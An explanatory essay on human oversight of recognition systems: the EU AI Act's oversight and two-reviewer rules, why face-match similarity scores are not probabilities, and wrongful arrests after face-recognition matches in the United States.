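A classifier could also show a set of plausible categories instead of one answer. In 2023, Straitouri and colleagues proposed using conformal prediction to help experts in this way. If the set contains the right category 95% of the time, and a person who must choose from it picks correctly 90% of the time when it does, their accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$. That is an improvement if they would otherwise be right 80% of the time. The person has no single answer to copy, but if they may choose only from the set, they can't correct the 5% of cases in which it leaves out the right category. On a yes-or-no question, the set gives the person either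 a single answer or both options, and showing both doesn't help them choose.

If checkers could see how other people voted, they would know when a case is contested, which the classifier's confidence often fails to show. But the votes could also bias them, since Howard and colleagues found that answers attributed to a human influenced people as much as answers attributed to a computer. They tested single answers rather than vote shares, and a 60/40 split might influence people less than a firm "same person". A cautious design would show the votes only after the checker has answered. A doctor who then learned that most colleagues would disagree could ask for a second opinion, and the first judgment would still be on record.

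## What do laws on human oversight require of recognition systems?

Laws on human oversight generally require that a trained person can check a recognition system's output and overrule it, but they rarely require evidence that this person catches mistakes. In police face recognition, several wrongful arrests happened even though people had looked at the match before acting on it.

### The European Union's rules

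The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people from a distance. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the "provider" and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer".

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

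A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which means comparing someone's face or other features with a database, typically without their active involvement. Checking that a traveller matches their own passport is not covered. Deployers may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can exempt the police and border authorities from it.

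The rule is also less strict than it sounds. According to *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in the Act's explanatory preamble, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It may be enough for the system's log to record both verifications automatically.

Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must also state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. This duty doesn't require confidence to be calibrated, so a provider could truthfully report 95% accuracy for a classifier that assigns 99.9% confidence to every answer.

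The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect need authorisation from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need it to first identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, which is when many wrong matches would enter an investigation. In either case, they may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output.

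### Which rules apply today?

None of these duties applies as of December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Systems | Oversight, accuracy and deployer duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including remote face recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
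| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A police force that starts using a face recognition system before December 2027 can therefore wait until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

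Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage.

Older data-protection law also applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. The article allows exceptions, with safeguards such as the rights to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police.

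The word "solely" is hard to apply, since an organisation could have an employee approve every output without thinking. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to an officer who nearly always accepts a face match, but this is uncertain because the case was about lending.

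### Why a similarity score isn't a probability

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, much like the features inside a classifier, and measures how close two lists are. One common measure is cosine similarity. If $u$ and $v$ are the lists for two photographs,

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and lower when they don't. The system may then convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

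The score depends only on the two photographs. The probability that they show the same person also depends on how many other people the system searched and whether the offender was among them. Suppose a stranger's photograph has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring 93 or more, and the offender's photograph always does. If the database has $N$ photographs and includes the offender with probability $q$, then over many searches the share of high scorers who really are the offender is about

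$$\frac{q}{q + N/100{,}000}$$

| Photographs searched | Strangers scoring 93 or more | Share correct if the offender is always in the database | Share correct if the offender is there half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 91% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 million | 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 10 million | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

The numbers are invented. The highest scorer is more likely than the others on the list to be the right person, but the same score of 93 can correspond to almost any probability that the match is correct.

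A detective who takes 93 to mean a 93% chance will also give too little weight to evidence in the suspect's favour. Suppose the suspect has an alibi of a kind that an innocent person is 20 times as likely to have as the offender. The alibi would reduce a 93% chance to 40%, which may seem enough to continue, but if the chance was really 9%, it would fall to 0.5%.

### A wrong match in Florida

Robert Dillon's case shows how a score can pass from person to person without anyone stopping it. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon lives more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the city. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. He sued in June 2026. The account that follows comes mostly from his side, and no court has tested it yet.

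Investigators allegedly photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen with a phone, according to *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit*. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office then ran the photographs through FACES, a system that 263 local police departments were using in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) says the software included Dillon in a list of possible matches, and the investigating officer treated this as a near-certain identification.

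Hoodline's *AI Mix-Up in Jacksonville Beach Slaps Pinellas Sheriff With Wrong Arrest Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a sergeant passed the result on as "a 93% match on facial features", wording that may have contributed to the arrest. Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told CBS News that facial recognition systems can't produce matches, only lists of possible leads. Dillon's lawyers also say that the warrant application left out licence-plate records and the restaurant's ordering records, which could have helped him.

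A restaurant employee also picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* says that police got the warrant using only this identification and the face match. The identification depended on the match, because a face search picks out the people in a database who most resemble the person in the footage. If it picks the wrong person, a witness is quite likely to make the same mistake. In a brief about an earlier arrest in Detroit, the ACLU (2024) called identifications made this way "inherently suggestive".

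Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after a face search returned his old driving licence photograph and a security contractor picked him out of a photo line-up. The contractor had seen the theft only on video, so the identification was a second comparison of the same pictures rather than eyewitness evidence.

### What American police have to do

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so the limits come mostly from the Constitution, state laws and police departments' own policies. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a detective in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy treats a face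 match only as a lead, not as enough to establish identity on its own.

In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective didn't have immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling doesn't decide whether he is liable.

This rule and the EU's ban on decisions based "solely" on a face match have the same gap. In Dillon's case, police could say they had corroboration because an employee had picked him out. The rules prevent this only if courts ask whether the second piece of evidence would have existed without the first. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams is stricter. It bars police from arresting someone based on a face match followed directly by a line-up, and requires evidence from another source that links the person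 to the crime. I think this is the best of the three rules, because phone records or a receipt can't be wrong merely because two people look alike.

### Do the rules' assumptions hold?

Reviewers can only catch errors in the cases they see. The EU's two-person rule covers every identification that a deployer wants to act on, whatever its score. It can't help when the system leaves the real offender off the list, because reviewers then have no correct identification to check. For most other high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't specify which cases a person has to see. If a deployer sends people only the low-confidence cases, they will miss the confident mistakes, as earlier sections showed.

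A reviewer may also not see what makes a case doubtful. An officer who receives only one name and a percentage can't tell whether twenty other people scored nearly as high. Sending the full list of candidates and scores, with the size of the database, would take almost no extra work.

The duty to interpret output correctly can be met only if reviewers can learn what the score means, and the evidence that they can is poor. In Dillon's case, the investigating officer allegedly treated a similarity score as near-certainty. The face-matching experiments in the previous section also found no clear benefit from telling people a system's accuracy or asking them to ignore its percentages, so being "aware" of automation bias may not help much either. Training might do more than a sentence of instructions, and courts are starting to examine it. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit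 comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) covers a wrongful-arrest case in Nevada that depends on what officers had learned about the technology.

The two-person rule also assumes that the second person adds something. Howard and colleagues' volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of pairs of different people when a label said "same person". If two reviewers each make this error with probability $e$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both accept a wrong match with probability

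$$e^2 + \rho\,e(1 - e)$$

If each reviewer has an error rate of $e = 0.25$, both are wrong in 6% of cases when their errors are independent, 16% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 25% when the second reviewer always repeats the first one's answer. Trained examiners should make fewer errors, but the chance that both are wrong would still rise with the correlation.

In practice, the two reviewers' judgements are unlikely to be independent. Both look at the same two photographs, and the system selects a wrong candidate because the faces are similar. Both may also know the system's score. The Act requires them to verify the match "separately", but doesn't forbid the second reviewer from knowing the first one's answer. Hiding the score and the first answer would remove two causes of shared error, but the faces would still look alike. Some correct matches would also fail. The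 same volunteers recognised only 72% of true pairs under a "same person" label, so two independent reviewers would both confirm only about 52%.

The evidence supports the first of the three assumptions for false matches, and gives little support to the other two. Regulators could find out how much this matters by testing reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 position paper, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, a regulator would confirm that a police force has two trained reviewers and a log. In an experiment, the regulator could mix pairs known to show different people in with the real candidates, and count how many the reviewers accept.

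### Accountability and appeal

Regulators and deployers can reply that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Even a reviewer who misses some wrong matches gives the person affected someone to question and a decision to appeal. Specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* make part of this argument, saying that oversight isn't meant to be a catch-all for managing risk, and that whether people followed the system's instructions will matter if it causes harm.

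This is a good argument, and the American cases support it. Osorio can sue a particular detective because that detective had a duty to investigate before seeking a warrant. In Ohio, a court excluded evidence from a search after a detective relied on a face match in the warrant application. The *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* from the NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, defends that decision, arguing that the detective presented an inference as a fact. Neither outcome depended on a reviewer spotting the error in time.

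But people can appeal only after they have been harmed. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four children, and that she spent months in jail before suing the city of Fargo for $10 million. People also can't challenge a face match if they never learn that police used one, so the EU's duty to document each search in the police file matters.

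Accountability also depends on what the record contains. If a log shows only that two people clicked "confirm", a judge may take it as strong evidence that the match was right, and the reviewers may be blamed for an error they had little chance of noticing. A more useful log would include the full list of candidates, the scores each reviewer saw, and what each reviewer thought before seeing the scores.
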